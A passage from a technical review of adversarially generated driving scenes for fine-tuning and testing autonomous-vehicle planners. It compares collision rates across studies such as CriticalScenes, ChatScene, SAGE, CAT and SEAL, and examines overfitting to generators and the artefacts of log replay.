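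where $v_{ref}$ is a reference impact speed. A planner that brakes too late therefore still earns something for hitting the other car more gently.

Seyam and colleagues compared their targeted scenes with three other sets of 50 scenes, using the same renderer and fine-tuning procedure. The recovery scenes have no adversary. They shift the ego vehicle off its recorded path and use similar human driving to lead it back. The scripted scenes put a stationary or oncoming vehicle in the ego vehicle's way. The untargeted scenes come from the generator of *Challenger* (2025), whose adversaries pass close to the ego vehicle's recorded path without touching it. The recorded path serves as the label for these scenes. The values after ± are standard deviations over three training runs.

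| Planner | Added scenes | NeuroNCAP collision rate (closed loop) | Challenger collision rate (open loop) | nuScenes collision rate (open loop) | nuScenes distance from human path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | None | 28.0% | 1.00% | 0.094% | 0.609 |
| SparseDrive | Recovery | 23.8% ± 2.5 | 0.94% | 0.114% | 0.636 |
| SparseDrive | Scripted | 17.9% ± 1.0 | 0.91% | 0.116% | 0.652 |
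| SparseDrive | Untargeted | 19.1% ± 0.9 | 0.87% | 0.135% | 0.689 |
| SparseDrive | Targeted | 12.2% ± 0.8 | 0.86% | 0.088% | 0.668 |
| DiffusionDrive | None | 37.5% | 1.67% | 0.079% | 0.574 |
| DiffusionDrive | Recovery | 34.7% ± 3.7 | 0.86% | 0.090% | 0.589 |
| DiffusionDrive | Scripted | 34.3% ± 1.5 | 0.78% | 0.095% | 0.580 |
| DiffusionDrive | Untargeted | 38.8% ± 4.5 | 0.63% | 0.080% | 0.580 |
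| DiffusionDrive | Targeted | 19.2% ± 4.6 | 1.02% | 0.071% | 0.580 |

The targeted scenes reduced closed-loop collisions most for both planners, and every training run on them beat the original planner. However, the experiment didn't test fine-tuning on ordinary recordings alone, which produced more than half of KING's improvement on its own scenarios. The missing control matters little for DiffusionDrive, because fine-tuning on the untargeted scenes left it no better than before, so extra training alone evidently doesn't help it. SparseDrive improved with every set, even the one without adversaries, so part of its 15.8-point gain may have come from any further training.

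Much of the targeted scenes' advantage over the other sets comes from tests in which vehicles cross from the side. SparseDrive's score in those tests rose from 3.40 to 4.91 with targeted scenes but only to 4.14 with scripted ones, which contained no crossing vehicles. Against oncoming vehicles, it did better with the scripted and untargeted scenes (4.13 and 4.28) than with the targeted ones (4.01). A scripted set with crossing vehicles might have closed some of the gap for SparseDrive. The case for targeting is stronger for DiffusionDrive, which scored best with targeted scenes in all three categories and gained much less from scenes aimed at SparseDrive than from scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive itself.

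As with KING, a planner that has become slower for any reason could also avoid collisions in the side tests, because *NeuroNCAP* sets them up so that the vehicles collide if the ego vehicle keeps its speed. General slowness probably doesn't explain DiffusionDrive's result. Its average distance from the human path in ordinary recordings grew by only 0.006 metres, whereas a plan that is half a metre per second too slow ends 1.5 metres short after three seconds. But DiffusionDrive may have learned to slow down for every vehicle near a junction, including those that aren't about to cross.

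### The open-loop test ranks the training sets differently

On nuScenes recordings, fine-tuning with targeted scenes slightly lowered the average collision rates of both planners. SparseDrive's distance from the human path rose by about 10%, within the 0.070-metre spread between training runs. These open-loop results rule out severe damage to ordinary driving, but they don't show how either planner would handle a full trip.

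*Challenger* also reports the share of samples in which the planned path hits anything within three seconds. For DiffusionDrive, this measure ranks the four training sets in almost the reverse order of the closed-loop test, NeuroNCAP. Training on the untargeted scenes gave the lowest collision rate on this measure but the highest on NeuroNCAP, and training on the targeted scenes gave the highest on this measure.

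One reason is that the ego vehicle, on its recorded path, passes every adversary safely without reacting, so a planner can do well by ignoring the adversary. The targeted scenes train it to react. The images may also matter, because MagicDriveV2 rendered the test and all four training sets. Recovery scenes, which contain no adversary, roughly halved DiffusionDrive's collision rate on Challenger, and familiarity with MagicDriveV2's video could account for some of that. It cannot explain the gains on NeuroNCAP, which renders its images by a different method.

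### What the surrogate misses

Seyam and colleagues compared the surrogates with the real planners on 5,119 recorded samples. The rates they report imply that the real DiffusionDrive planned a collision in about 68 of these. Its surrogate predicted about 37 of those collisions, plus about 18 that the real planner did not plan. SparseDrive's surrogate predicted about 47 of the roughly 82 collisions that the real SparseDrive planned.

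Falsely predicted collisions waste little more than rendering time. Missed collisions are more serious, because nothing steers the search toward scenes in which only the real planner would crash. This may be why DiffusionDrive received so few head-on scenes. Oncoming vehicles remained the hardest category for both planners after retraining.

The study covers two planners and one closed-loop simulator. The adversary in every generated scene is a single vehicle, never a pedestrian or cyclist.

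### Scenes that target no particular planner

*CriticalScenes* generates scenes without running the planner, yet fine-tuning SparseDrive with 100 of them lowered its collision rate on NeuroNCAP from 52.7% to 28.2%. Each version was tested over 2,000 drives, and collisions fell in all three categories. This suggests that the planner doesn't have to be part of the search.

Giving SparseDrive the nine extra evasive trajectories without further training raised the collision rate to 57.0%. *CriticalScenes* attributes the improvement after fine-tuning to the generated scenes, but the fine-tuning data also included 100 ordinary scenes. A version fine-tuned only on the ordinary scenes would have shown how much the generated ones added.

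The second planner, UniAD, hardly improved in collision rate, which fell from 66.7% to 65.2%. It crashed into stationary vehicles less often but had slightly more crashes in the other two categories. UniAD had looked like the bigger success in open-loop testing. On 20 held-out generated scenes, the distance between its planned position three seconds ahead and the escape label fell from 16.77 metres to 1.99. *CriticalScenes* suggests that UniAD's collision rate may have barely changed because the planner received no new trajectories to choose from, but does not test this explanation.

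SparseDrive's collision rate before retraining varies widely between studies. On NeuroNCAP, Seyam and colleagues measured 28.0%, *CriticalScenes* 52.7%, and *ImagiDrive* (2025) 93.9%. The gap is widest for stationary vehicles. Seyam and colleagues report a score of 4.935 out of 5 in those scenarios, and each collision lowers a drive's score by at least one point, so SparseDrive hit the vehicle in at most 6.5% of drives. *CriticalScenes* reports a collision rate of 56.3%, and *ImagiDrive* 93.4%. These gaps must come from differences in how each team ran the planner or the benchmark. The retrained SparseDrive in *CriticalScenes* crashes about as often as the original in the study by Seyam and colleagues, so only the changes within each study are very informative.

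### Can recovery data do the same job at scale?

Recovery data addresses the drift described in the first section. For the cut-in scenario, a recovery scene might place the ego vehicle too close to the lane marking and show it how to return to the middle, but the neighbouring car would not cut in. That may be why 50 recovery scenes prevented so few collisions. The small number of scenes may also be a reason, since recovery data is normally used in far larger amounts.

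In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) generated 147,000 recovery scenes from about 100,000 recorded scenarios by moving the ego vehicle up to 20 metres along the road and up to 2 metres sideways. Simulated traffic reacted, so some scenes include near-collisions and cut-ins that nobody designed. As the label for each scene, they used a trajectory from recorded human driving that would return the ego vehicle to its logged position. They also made 237,000 scenes in which a rule-based planner that knows the exact positions of all vehicles chose the best path from the new position, without having to return to the logged one.

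Three kinds of planner were trained from scratch on recordings and simulated scenes together. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine at-fault collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort. The hard test consists of 244 difficult recorded scenarios and 4,164 simulated variations on them. The broad test consists of 12,146 recorded scenarios.

| Planner | Test | Recordings only | With recovery scenes | With the rule-based planner's scenes |
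|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | Hard | 24.4 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | Hard | 27.5 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| GTRS-Dense | Hard | 38.3 | 43.0 | 46.1 |
| LTF | Broad | 81.5 | 83.6 | 84.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | Broad | 84.2 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| GTRS-Dense | Broad | 82.3 | 83.4 | 84.0 |

In large numbers, recovery scenes helped every planner on both tests. The gains levelled off sooner than with the rule-based planner's scenes, which Tian and colleagues explain by saying that paths become repetitive when they always lead back to the same log. Recovery scenes can still be the better choice for reducing collisions alone. On the simulated half of the hard test, they raised LTF's score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 79.4 to 88.9, while the rule-based planner's scenes raised it to 85.5. However, LTF's progress score fell from 83.8 to 77.3 with recovery scenes.

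These results don't show whether 147,000 recovery scenes would work better than 50 targeted ones, because Tian and colleagues did not test on NeuroNCAP and their scores can't be converted into its collision rates. Seyam and colleagues' comparison shows only that targeted scenes achieve more per scene, which matters a lot when each takes 1.4 GPU-hours to render. Methods that reconstruct a recorded street and then move the cars in it need much less processing. *CriticalScenes* takes about 20 minutes per finished scenario, including the scenario's share of the reconstruction.

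*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also varies only the ego vehicle's motion, but it uses the resulting drives to train two added networks and leaves the original planner unchanged. One network proposes corrections to the planner's path. The other predicts the long-term consequences of each corrected path, including collisions, and picks the best. In ten closed-loop scenes with adversarial vehicles, this raised UniAD's average route completion from 11.4% to 95.1%. A planner that imitated the safe parts of the same generated drives completed only 20.2%. The comparison is weak evidence because that planner does not appear to have started from UniAD and ten scenes are very few. Still, it fits the SafeFusion result, in which learning to predict the outcomes of many paths made good use of data that training on a single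 label would waste.

### Pedestrians who step out from behind a vehicle

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, came closer to an imitation-learned version of CAT. They inserted a parked vehicle into reconstructed streets and had a pedestrian walk out from behind it 1.1 to 2 seconds before a collision. A rule-based expert supplied the labels. After each of five training rounds, they measured how often the planner still failed at each level of difficulty and generated more scenes at the levels where it failed most. Unlike CAT, the generator does not search for attacks on the planner.

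For the planner ReCogDrive, updating this mix after every round resulted in 75.1% of open-loop plans being collision-free. Keeping the mix chosen after the first round gave 72.3%, and ignoring the failures gave about 69%.

Closed-loop results were less predictable. After the open-loop training, ReCogDrive's pedestrian collision rate fell from 43.6% to 9.8%, but AutoVLA's rose from 35.6% to 74.9%, even though AutoVLA had also improved a great deal in open loop. Two more rounds of training, this time in closed loop, reduced AutoVLA's rate to 12.3%.

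The study also shows how easily a planner learns to brake even when there is no hazard. Each scene had a control, the same street and parked vehicle without the pedestrian. When Luo and colleagues left the controls out of ReCogDrive's training, its share of collision-free plans rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, but its progress score in the control scenes dropped from 0.669 to 0.224. Even when trained with the controls, ReCogDrive and AutoVLA improved mainly by slowing down before they reached the parked vehicle, as the expert did in both versions of the scene. They learned much less about braking once the pedestrian appeared.

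Luo and colleagues then tested ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original passed safely in one of five trials and the version with open-loop training in four. If these two versions were equally safe, the five safe trials would still split at least this far in favor of the retrained one about one time in ten. The version with additional closed-loop training, which had the fewest collisions in simulation, passed safely in two trials.

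## Do the gains hold against adversaries absent from training?

A retrained planner may crash less because it has become better at avoiding collisions, or only because it has learned the patterns in one generator's scenarios. To find out which, researchers have to test it against a different adversary. They can change the adversary in four ways, each of which rules out a different explanation for a lower crash rate.

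### Four tests and what they rule out

In a held-out test, the fine-tuned planner drives through generated scenes that it did not see in training, but that the generator built against the planner before fine-tuning. Passing shows that the planner did not just memorize individual scenes, but it could still have avoided the adversaries by chance, because they follow fixed paths, as in KING, and a planner that drives slightly slower can miss them.

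In a re-attack, the same generator searches for new attacks on the retrained planner. The generator can shift an adversary's path until the vehicles collide, so the planner can't pass just by arriving slightly later. But the planner can still pass without being able to handle kinds of attack that this generator never produces.

An other-planner test uses scenes that the same generator built against a different planner. Passing it shows that the improvement extends beyond the retrained planner's former weaknesses. But these scenes can be quite easy. *ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) selected scenes that were hard for a policy trained with SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm. An SAC policy crashed in 81% of one generator's scenes, but a policy trained with a different algorithm, PPO, crashed in only 31%.

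An other-generator test uses adversaries from a method not used in training. Passing shows that the planner has learned something that isn't specific to one attack method. The test is hardest when the new generator designs its attacks against the retrained planner. Hand-written scenarios, such as KING's Town10 junctions, are a milder version because nobody adjusts them to the planner.

The tests are ordered by how much evidence a pass would provide, not by how often the planner is likely to crash. Attacking the fine-tuned planner again may well cause more crashes than using scenes built for another planner.

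| Study | Planner | Held-out test | Re-attack | Other-planner test | Other-generator test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | Learned from human driving, with safety costs | Probably | No | Yes | No |
| KING | Imitation-learned | Yes | No | No | Hand-written junctions |
| *CriticalScenes* | Imitation-learned | Open loop only | No | No | NeuroNCAP |
| Seyam and colleagues | Imitation-learned | No | No | No, but they swapped training scenes | NeuroNCAP |
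| CAT | Reinforcement-learned | No | Yes | No | In later work on SAGE |
| SAGE | Reinforcement-learned | No | Probably | No | Yes |
| ChatScene | Reinforcement-learned | Yes, pooled with other generators | No | No | Yes, pooled |

SAGE is marked "probably" because Nie and colleagues seem to have generated new attacks for each policy they tested. The table omits AlignADV, by Mei and colleagues, because it is unclear which generator produced its test scenarios.

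### How a planner can overfit to one generator

In the cut-in example, suppose the neighbouring car starts ahead of the ego vehicle in every generated training scene, and every escape label shows braking at 3 metres per second squared. The planner could fit these labels equally well by learning to brake when a car moves into the space ahead of it, or by learning to brake when any neighbouring car crosses the lane marking. Testing on held-out cut-ins from the same generator can't show which rule it has learned, because both rules avoid a collision in all of them.

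Now the generator attacks the retrained planner. Cutting in from ahead no longer causes a crash, so the search tries other positions. It finds one where the neighbour drives at 15 metres per second, the same speed as the ego vehicle, and changes lanes with its front bumper 3 metres behind the ego vehicle's rear bumper. This is rude but harmless if the ego vehicle holds its speed, as the old planner would have done. A planner that brakes for any car crossing the marking closes the gap itself:

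$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times t^2 = 3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.4 \text{ seconds.}$$

Braking prevented a collision in every cut-in during training, but here it causes the merging car to hit the ego vehicle from behind at a relative speed of about 4 metres per second, unless the merging driver also brakes.

This scene is solvable, so it could be added to the training set with steady speed as its label. The planner would then have to account for the neighbour's position, and the next re-attack would search for another mistake. A generator that discards rear-end crashes, as *CriticalScenes* mostly does, might never expose this mistake. Ordinary driving data could also prevent it, since human drivers often merge closely behind other cars. That depends on how many such merges the recordings contain and how heavily the generated scenes outweigh them.

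A planner could also overfit to how its generator chooses the attacker. The tests in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) use one adversary per scene, a vehicle that the Waymo dataset already marks as an object of interest. A policy trained under the same rule would never face an attack from any other vehicle. CARS, the generator in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), can instead change attackers during a scene. In 12 to 16% of drives, it switched to a vehicle that had become the greater threat, which a generator with a fixed attacker would have missed.

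A policy could also learn to recognize an attacker by how it drives. When Nie and colleagues generated attacks on an ego vehicle that repeated its recorded path, CAT's adversaries had an average line-crossing penalty of 9.08, compared with 1.08 for SAGE's most aggressive setting. A policy trained with CAT might learn to brake when a car crosses a line it shouldn't, and then react too late to an adversary that drives normally until the last moment. Nobody has checked whether trained policies do this. If they do, training with CAT would lower the crash rate more under CAT's attacks than under SAGE's.

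Researchers working on image classification met a similar problem in the 2010s. Classifiers trained on images that a weak attack had altered in a single step learned to resist that attack, but stronger attacks that took many small steps still fooled them. In some cases, training had only made the single step less effective at finding harmful changes, which still existed. A driving planner could likewise pass a re-attack by the same generator if retraining made its crashes harder for that generator to find without making them less common.

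### Swapping training scenes between two planners

Seyam and colleagues tested how much the benefit of generated scenes depends on which planner the scenes were generated against. They fine-tuned each planner, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, on the 50 scenes generated against it and, in separate runs, on the 50 generated against the other. They then ran every version on the same NeuroNCAP tests. The table gives the collision rates.

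| Training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Generated against SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| Generated against DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

Each planner improved most when fine-tuned on the scenes aimed at it, which Seyam and colleagues take as evidence that targeting works. If one set were simply better, both planners should have done best with that set. For both planners, each of the three runs on its own scenes scored higher than all three runs on the other planner's scenes. If the two sets were equally good for a given planner, its results would fall this way by chance about one time in 20. However, every run used the same 50 scenes per target, so we don't know how much the result would change if the search produced a new set.

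The same results also show that part of the gain is specific to the planner the scenes were generated against. SparseDrive kept 12.3 of its 15.8 points of improvement when it trained on the other planner's scenes, but DiffusionDrive kept only 6.7 of its 18.3. Although those scenes came from a compute-intensive search, they left DiffusionDrive with a 30.8% collision rate, the same rate it reached with solved escape labels and simple scripted scenes that put a stationary or oncoming car in its way.

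The two sets differ both in their mix of attack types and in the adversaries' exact paths, so it is less clear which of these has to match the planner. If the mix explains the difference, engineers could work out which attack types a planner needs and script more of them without attacking a surrogate, but if the exact paths matter, they need the search. Seyam and colleagues expect attacks of the same type to differ between the two planners as well, but they did not separate the two explanations by training on sets with the same mix of types.

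One result suggests that the planners learned more than how to handle the attack types they trained on. DiffusionDrive's own training set contained almost no head-on threats, yet its NeuroNCAP score against oncoming vehicles rose from 3.22 to 3.86 out of 5. Training on scripted scenes that did include oncoming vehicles raised it only to 3.30, although the diffusion-based expert labeled those scenes instead of the solver. The planner may have learned a more general way to respond to a vehicle in its path, or it may have become more cautious.

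The halved collision rates on NeuroNCAP are better evidence than a held-out test on Seyam and colleagues' own attacks would have been, because NeuroNCAP's adversaries come from a different source than the training scenes. But NeuroNCAP doesn't search for a planner's remaining weaknesses.

The exchange gives another reason to attack a planner again after retraining, because fine-tuning changes how it responds. If scenes generated against SparseDrive miss many of DiffusionDrive's weaknesses, scenes generated against DiffusionDrive before fine-tuning may also miss weaknesses it has afterward, though its two versions are much more alike than the two planners are.

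### Training on one generator, testing on five

Zhang, Xu and Li ran a broader test with a reinforcement-learned policy. Their generator, ChatScene, asks a language model to describe a dangerous situation, such as a pedestrian running out from behind a bus stop. It splits the description into the adversary's behaviour, the road layout and the starting positions. It then finds matching code for each part in a database and assembles the code into a program for the CARLA simulator. The program draws values such as the adversary's speed at random from a range. After every ten simulations, ChatScene narrows the range to within one standard deviation of the average value that caused crashes.

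Zhang, Xu and Li compared their scenario generator with four others, including a version of AdvSim, in eight types of traffic situation. For each situation, they selected about 100 scenes per generator that were hard for an SAC policy, spread over ten routes. They then fine-tuned this policy on one generator's scenes from the first eight routes, separately for each situation, and tested it on scenes from all five generators on the last two routes.

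The tables below show the resulting collision rates in percent, split in two for width.

| Training scenes | Straight obstacle | Turning obstacle | Lane changing | Vehicle passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| Learning-to-collide | 12 | 22 | 51 | 3 |
| AdvSim | 23 | 5 | 53 | 0 |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 22 | 20 | 39 | 0 |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 14 | 13 | 30 | 0 |
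| ChatScene | 3 | 1 | 11 | 5 |

| Training scenes | Red-light running | Unprotected left turn | Right turn | Crossing negotiation | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 67 | 46 | 60 | 55.9 |
| Learning-to-collide | 29 | 0 | 37 | 14 | 21.0 |
| AdvSim | 22 | 5 | 41 | 23 | 21.6 |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 4 | 22 | 19 | 14 | 17.6 |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 18 | 0 | 23 | 9 | 13.5 |
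| ChatScene | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4.3 |

The table covers every combination of training generator and situation, but it doesn't separate the test scenes by generator. A policy trained on AdvSim scenes might avoid every AdvSim attack and still crash often in scenes from other generators, and the table would show only the average.

We can still estimate the minimum improvement against unfamiliar generators. Two of ten routes contain about 20 scenes from each generator, so about 80 of every 100 test scenes came from generators that the policy had not trained on. Before fine-tuning, the policy crashed in about 56 of 100 scenes. Even if it had crashed in all 20 scenes from one generator, it would have crashed in 36 of the other 80, so its crash rate on those was at least about 45%. After training on AdvSim scenes, it crashed in about 22 of 100. Even if all 22 crashes were in other generators' scenes,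 the crash rate there was at most about 27%. By the same reasoning, the rate after training on ChatScene scenes was at most about 5%. All five training sets therefore helped against unfamiliar generators.

Variety may explain why ChatScene's scenes helped most. Zhang, Xu and Li measured how far apart the adversary's paths were, on average, in different scenes of the same scenario. The distance was 4.57 metres for ChatScene, 1.69 for Adversarial Trajectory Optimization and less than 0.6 for the other three. The two policies fine-tuned on the most varied attacks were also the two best. But ChatScene's attacks were also more effective, causing crashes in 83% of test drives before any fine-tuning, compared with 58 to 68% for the others. With only five generators, we can't tell whether variety or effectiveness mattered more.

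The result is less relevant to imitation-learned planners because the policy received only four measurements: the distance to the next route point, the ego vehicle's forward speed, how fast it was turning, and whether there was a vehicle in front. With so little information about a car approaching from the side, the policy could hardly learn a separate response to each kind of attack, but it could learn to slow down.

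Zhang, Xu and Li saw that the policy tended to stop after long training, so they saved versions during training and reported the one with the lowest collision rate among those that completed more than 30% of the route. They chose this threshold because the attacks usually happen after that point. A policy could still meet it while failing to finish most of its routes, and they report no completion rates after fine-tuning. Counting crashes can't reveal this problem in any of the four tests, because a policy that stops early avoids many attacks, whichever generator produced them.

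### Separate results for three generators

Nie and colleagues report results separately for each test generator. The earlier comparison of SAGE and CAT tested policies on SAGE's attacks. The table below adds the same policies' collision rates on scenes from CAT and the rule-based generator.

| Training | SAGE's attacks | CAT's attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 44% ± 6 | 45.4% ± 5.1 | 46.1% ± 4.6 |
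| SAGE with dual curriculum | 31% ± 2 | 30.7% ± 3.7 | 33.4% ± 3.8 |
| CAT | 37% ± 4 | 29.8% ± 5.0 | 38.9% ± 4.4 |
| Rule-based attacks | 33% ± 2 | 34.8% ± 2.8 | 29.3% ± 4.3 |

Training with CAT lowered the collision rate by 15.6 points under CAT's own attacks but by only about 7 points under each of the other two generators. Training on rule-based attacks lowered it by 16.8 points under those attacks and by about 11 under the others, so more of the gain carried over. Training with SAGE lowered it by 13 to 15 points in all three tests. The spreads are large enough that the exact fraction of each gain that carries over is uncertain, but the pattern is consistent with the CAT-trained policy overfitting to CAT's attacks.

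Which training method looks better depends on the test generator. The policy trained with CAT beats the one trained with rule-based attacks by five points under CAT's attacks, but loses to it by four under SAGE's and by almost ten under rule-based attacks.

Caution probably explains some of the rule-based policy's success. Under SAGE's attacks, it drove about a third more slowly than the policy trained only on recordings, and it completed the smallest share of its routes in all three tests. The SAGE policy drove slightly faster than the one trained on recordings and completed more of its routes than any other policy, so slowness probably doesn't explain its lower collision rate, which Nie and colleagues attribute to the curriculum.

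SAGE and CAT both build on DenseTNT, so they are not completely independent. The rule-based attacks are the bigger change for a policy trained with either one, and the policy trained with SAGE did only slightly worse against them.

Other recent papers add less to this comparison. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also plans to test each trained agent against several generators. *Adv-BMT* (2025) tests its policies on recorded scenes and on collisions from its own generator, and finds that generating new attacks during training works slightly better than using a fixed set. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a split much like ChatScene's for its own generator, ScenGE, and reports the best results for a policy trained on ScenGE scenes. Like ChatScene's result, this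 one comes from the team that built the winning generator, so an outside test would be more convincing.

### Some attacks are impossible to pass

Even if retraining worked, a planner may crash under a new generator because the generator produced a collision that no reasonable driver could have avoided. Generators differ a great deal in how often they produce such collisions.

Xiao and colleagues checked whether the crashes were avoidable, using a model of a careful and competent driver from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. They kept the adversary's path fixed and let the model control how hard the ego vehicle braked along its recorded path. If the model avoided the crash, they counted it as the tested system's failure. The table also shows how often each generator's adversaries exceeded limits on acceleration, jerk or sideways acceleration.

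| Generator | Collisions the careful driver would have avoided | Time steps beyond the physical limits |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Rule-based attack inspired by CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

Suppose an attack like the rule-based one makes a planner crash in 40 of 100 scenes, and the careful driver model could have avoided 21% of those crashes. A retrained planner that braked as well as that model would still crash in about 32 scenes. It would have learned everything the model could do, but someone who saw only the drop from 40 to 32 might conclude that the retraining had mostly failed.

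The model can brake but not swerve, so it underestimates how many crashes were avoidable. Rempe and colleagues' search, which could also steer and use hindsight, found an escape in more than 80% of STRIVE's crashes, compared with 7.3% here. They also attacked a different planner, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But the difference shows that a collision rate from a test on another generator's scenarios is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which crashes they considered avoidable, and by what kind of driver.

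### The re-attack that is missing

None of the imitation-learning papers discussed here reports attacking the planner again after fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues came closest by adjusting their pedestrian scenes to the planners' failures after each round but did not search for new ways to cause a crash.

One test would run the generator against the old planner and the retrained one for the same computing time, and compare how many crashes it found that a planner could have avoided. If it found just as many with the retrained planner, retraining would have replaced the old weaknesses with new ones. The test should also include a planner fine-tuned only on ordinary driving, to show how much of any improvement came from the generated scenes.

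At 180 seconds per route, attacking one planner with KING on 100 routes would take five hours. Attacking camera-based planners takes more compute, but Seyam and colleagues already have most of what they need. Because fine-tuning left the perception layers unchanged, the surrogate's adapter should still work, at least roughly, when connected to a copy of the new planning head. Finding 50 attacks and rendering them to try on the real planner would then take roughly 100 GPU-hours, about as much as the first time.

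## Do the gains appear in recorded real traffic?

The gains often appear in recorded real traffic for reinforcement-learned policies, but one well-known method, CAT, no longer prevented crashes when the recordings were difficult. There is hardly any evidence about planners trained to imitate escape maneuvers. The nuScenes tests by Seyam and colleagues were open-loop, and no study discussed so far appears to have fine-tuned a planner on such maneuvers and then tested it in closed loop on unaltered recordings.

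### The car behind that would have braked

Most closed-loop tests on recordings use log replay, which can produce crashes that real traffic would not. In the original log of the cut-in example, the neighbouring car never leaves its lane. Suppose the log also contains a third car 15 metres behind the ego vehicle, also travelling at 15 metres per second. Suppose too that retraining has made the planner brake for neighbouring cars, so it slows at 2 metres per second squared for 1.5 seconds and then holds 12 metres per second. During braking, the gap behind the ego vehicle shrinks by 2.25 metres to 12.75 metres. The replayed car keeps its recorded speed, so it closes the gap at 3 metres per second and hits the ego vehicle 4.25 seconds after the braking ends.

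A real driver would have avoided this crash easily. Someone who waited 1.5 seconds and then slowed at 1 metre per second squared, roughly the effect of lifting off the accelerator, would have matched the ego vehicle's speed with 8.25 metres to spare. The result also depends on the length of the clip, because the false crash comes 5.75 seconds after the braking starts and so would appear in a ten-second test but not a five-second one.

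But the planner is at fault in some rear-end crashes. If it had braked to a standstill at 6 metres per second squared for no reason, a following driver who reacted after one second and then braked just as hard would have used up the whole 15-metre gap.

Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) found both kinds in *SimNet*. They tested an imitation-learned planner modelled on ChauffeurNet in log replay, then with a neural network driving the other cars so that they responded to it. The planner had 60 rear collisions in log replay and 2 in reactive traffic. Some of the 60 were false, as in the example above. In others, the planner had failed to set off at a green light.

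The reactive test also revealed a fault that had not shown up in log replay. The number of scenes in which the planner was too passive rose from 32 to 124, partly because it waited at junctions for neighbouring cars to move first. In log replay those cars always moved when they had in the recording, but in reactive traffic they sometimes waited too, so no car moved.

Log replay becomes less reliable the further the ego vehicle departs from the recorded path. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave the ego vehicle a different but drivable path in 2,636 recorded scenes, and replayed cars collided with it in 83.46% of them. They picked paths that would force other drivers to respond, so this rate is far higher than in an ordinary test.

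Making the traffic react doesn't always lower the collision rate. *REINS* (2026) tested planners on recorded motorway traffic, switching cars near the ego vehicle to a rule-based driving model once they began to interact with it. The collision rate rose from 6.12% to 6.94% for the paper's own planner and from 12.78% to 15.36% for a rival, Plan-R1. According to *Towards learning-based planning*, nuPlan's reactive traffic doesn't include reactive pedestrians or cyclists, because their behaviour is hard to model. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces nuPlan's rule-based drivers with a learned model, which may make them more realistic, though they are still simulated.

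Even a perfect simulation of ordinary recordings would contain few dangerous encounters. CAT cut crashes by about a third in log replay, but human drivers had got through those scenes safely, so the policy may largely be making fewer elementary mistakes. To test whether a policy has learned to handle danger, researchers need recordings of near misses.

### SEAL's test on hard recordings

*SEAL* includes such a test. Its generator starts from the same 32 candidate paths as CAT but scores them differently. For each path, a neural network predicts two quantities:

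$$f_{coll} = e^{-d/8}, \qquad f_{diff} = 1 - e^{-D/8}$$

$d$ is the smallest distance between the two vehicles, and $D$ sums, over all time steps, the ego vehicle's distance from where it was on its previous drive through the scene. SEAL picks the path with the highest predicted sum, so a path that forces a hard swerve can score well without a collision. The adversary follows this path until shortly before the expected moment of danger, when a learned policy takes over and responds to the ego vehicle's actions.

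The researchers trained the ego policies by reinforcement learning in 400 Waymo scenes. For the hard test, they randomly drew 100 recorded scenes in which two interacting road users both had movements in the top fifth of the dataset on an existing measure of safety relevance. The table gives the median of four training runs for these scenes and for 100 ordinary ones, all without generated adversaries. GOOSE is another generator, which learns to reshape the adversary's path by trial and error.

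| Training | Ordinary: reached goal | Ordinary: crashed | Ordinary: left road | Hard: reached goal | Hard: crashed | Hard: left road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 48% | 21% | 28% | 28% | 38% | 33% |
| GOOSE | 44% | 23% | 34% | 19% | 42% | 36% |
| CAT | 50% | 15% | 36% | 24% | 38% | 37% |
| SEAL | 59% | 15% | 27% | 38% | 29% | 33% |

Training with SEAL lowered the crash rate by nine percentage points in the hard recordings, so training against generated adversaries can help in dangerous real traffic. Training with CAT lowered the crash rate by six points in ordinary recordings, about as much as in CAT's own experiment, but did not lower it in the hard ones.

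CAT's crash rate in ordinary recordings also makes its policy look somewhat safer than it is. A drive ends when the vehicle crashes or leaves the road, so a policy that leaves the road early cannot crash later. Compared with the policy trained without adversaries, the CAT policy crashed less often but left the road more often, and its rate of reaching the goal was only two points higher, while the SEAL policy gained 11 points.

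One reason for the difference may be that the generated crashes don't resemble the ones policies have in recorded traffic. When policies crashed in the hard recordings, the vehicles collided at an average of 2.2 metres per second, and never head-on. In CAT's scenes they collided at 4.1 metres per second, and 7.1% of crashes were head-on. In SEAL's, they collided at 2.95 metres per second, and 9.2% were head-on.

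Log replay may have worsened CAT's result in the hard scenes. In one scene that *SEAL* describes, the CAT policy starts to merge, hesitates and slows down, and a car hits it from behind. *SEAL* presents this as poor driving, and it may be, but the car behind was following a fixed path and could not brake as its real driver might have.

The headline improvement of more than 20% is relative to the best competing policy in each of five tests. The average gain in reaching the goal is about seven percentage points. Even the best policy crashed in 29% of the hard scenes, while replaying the human's path through them produced a crash in only 1%.

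### Hard recordings with traffic that reacts

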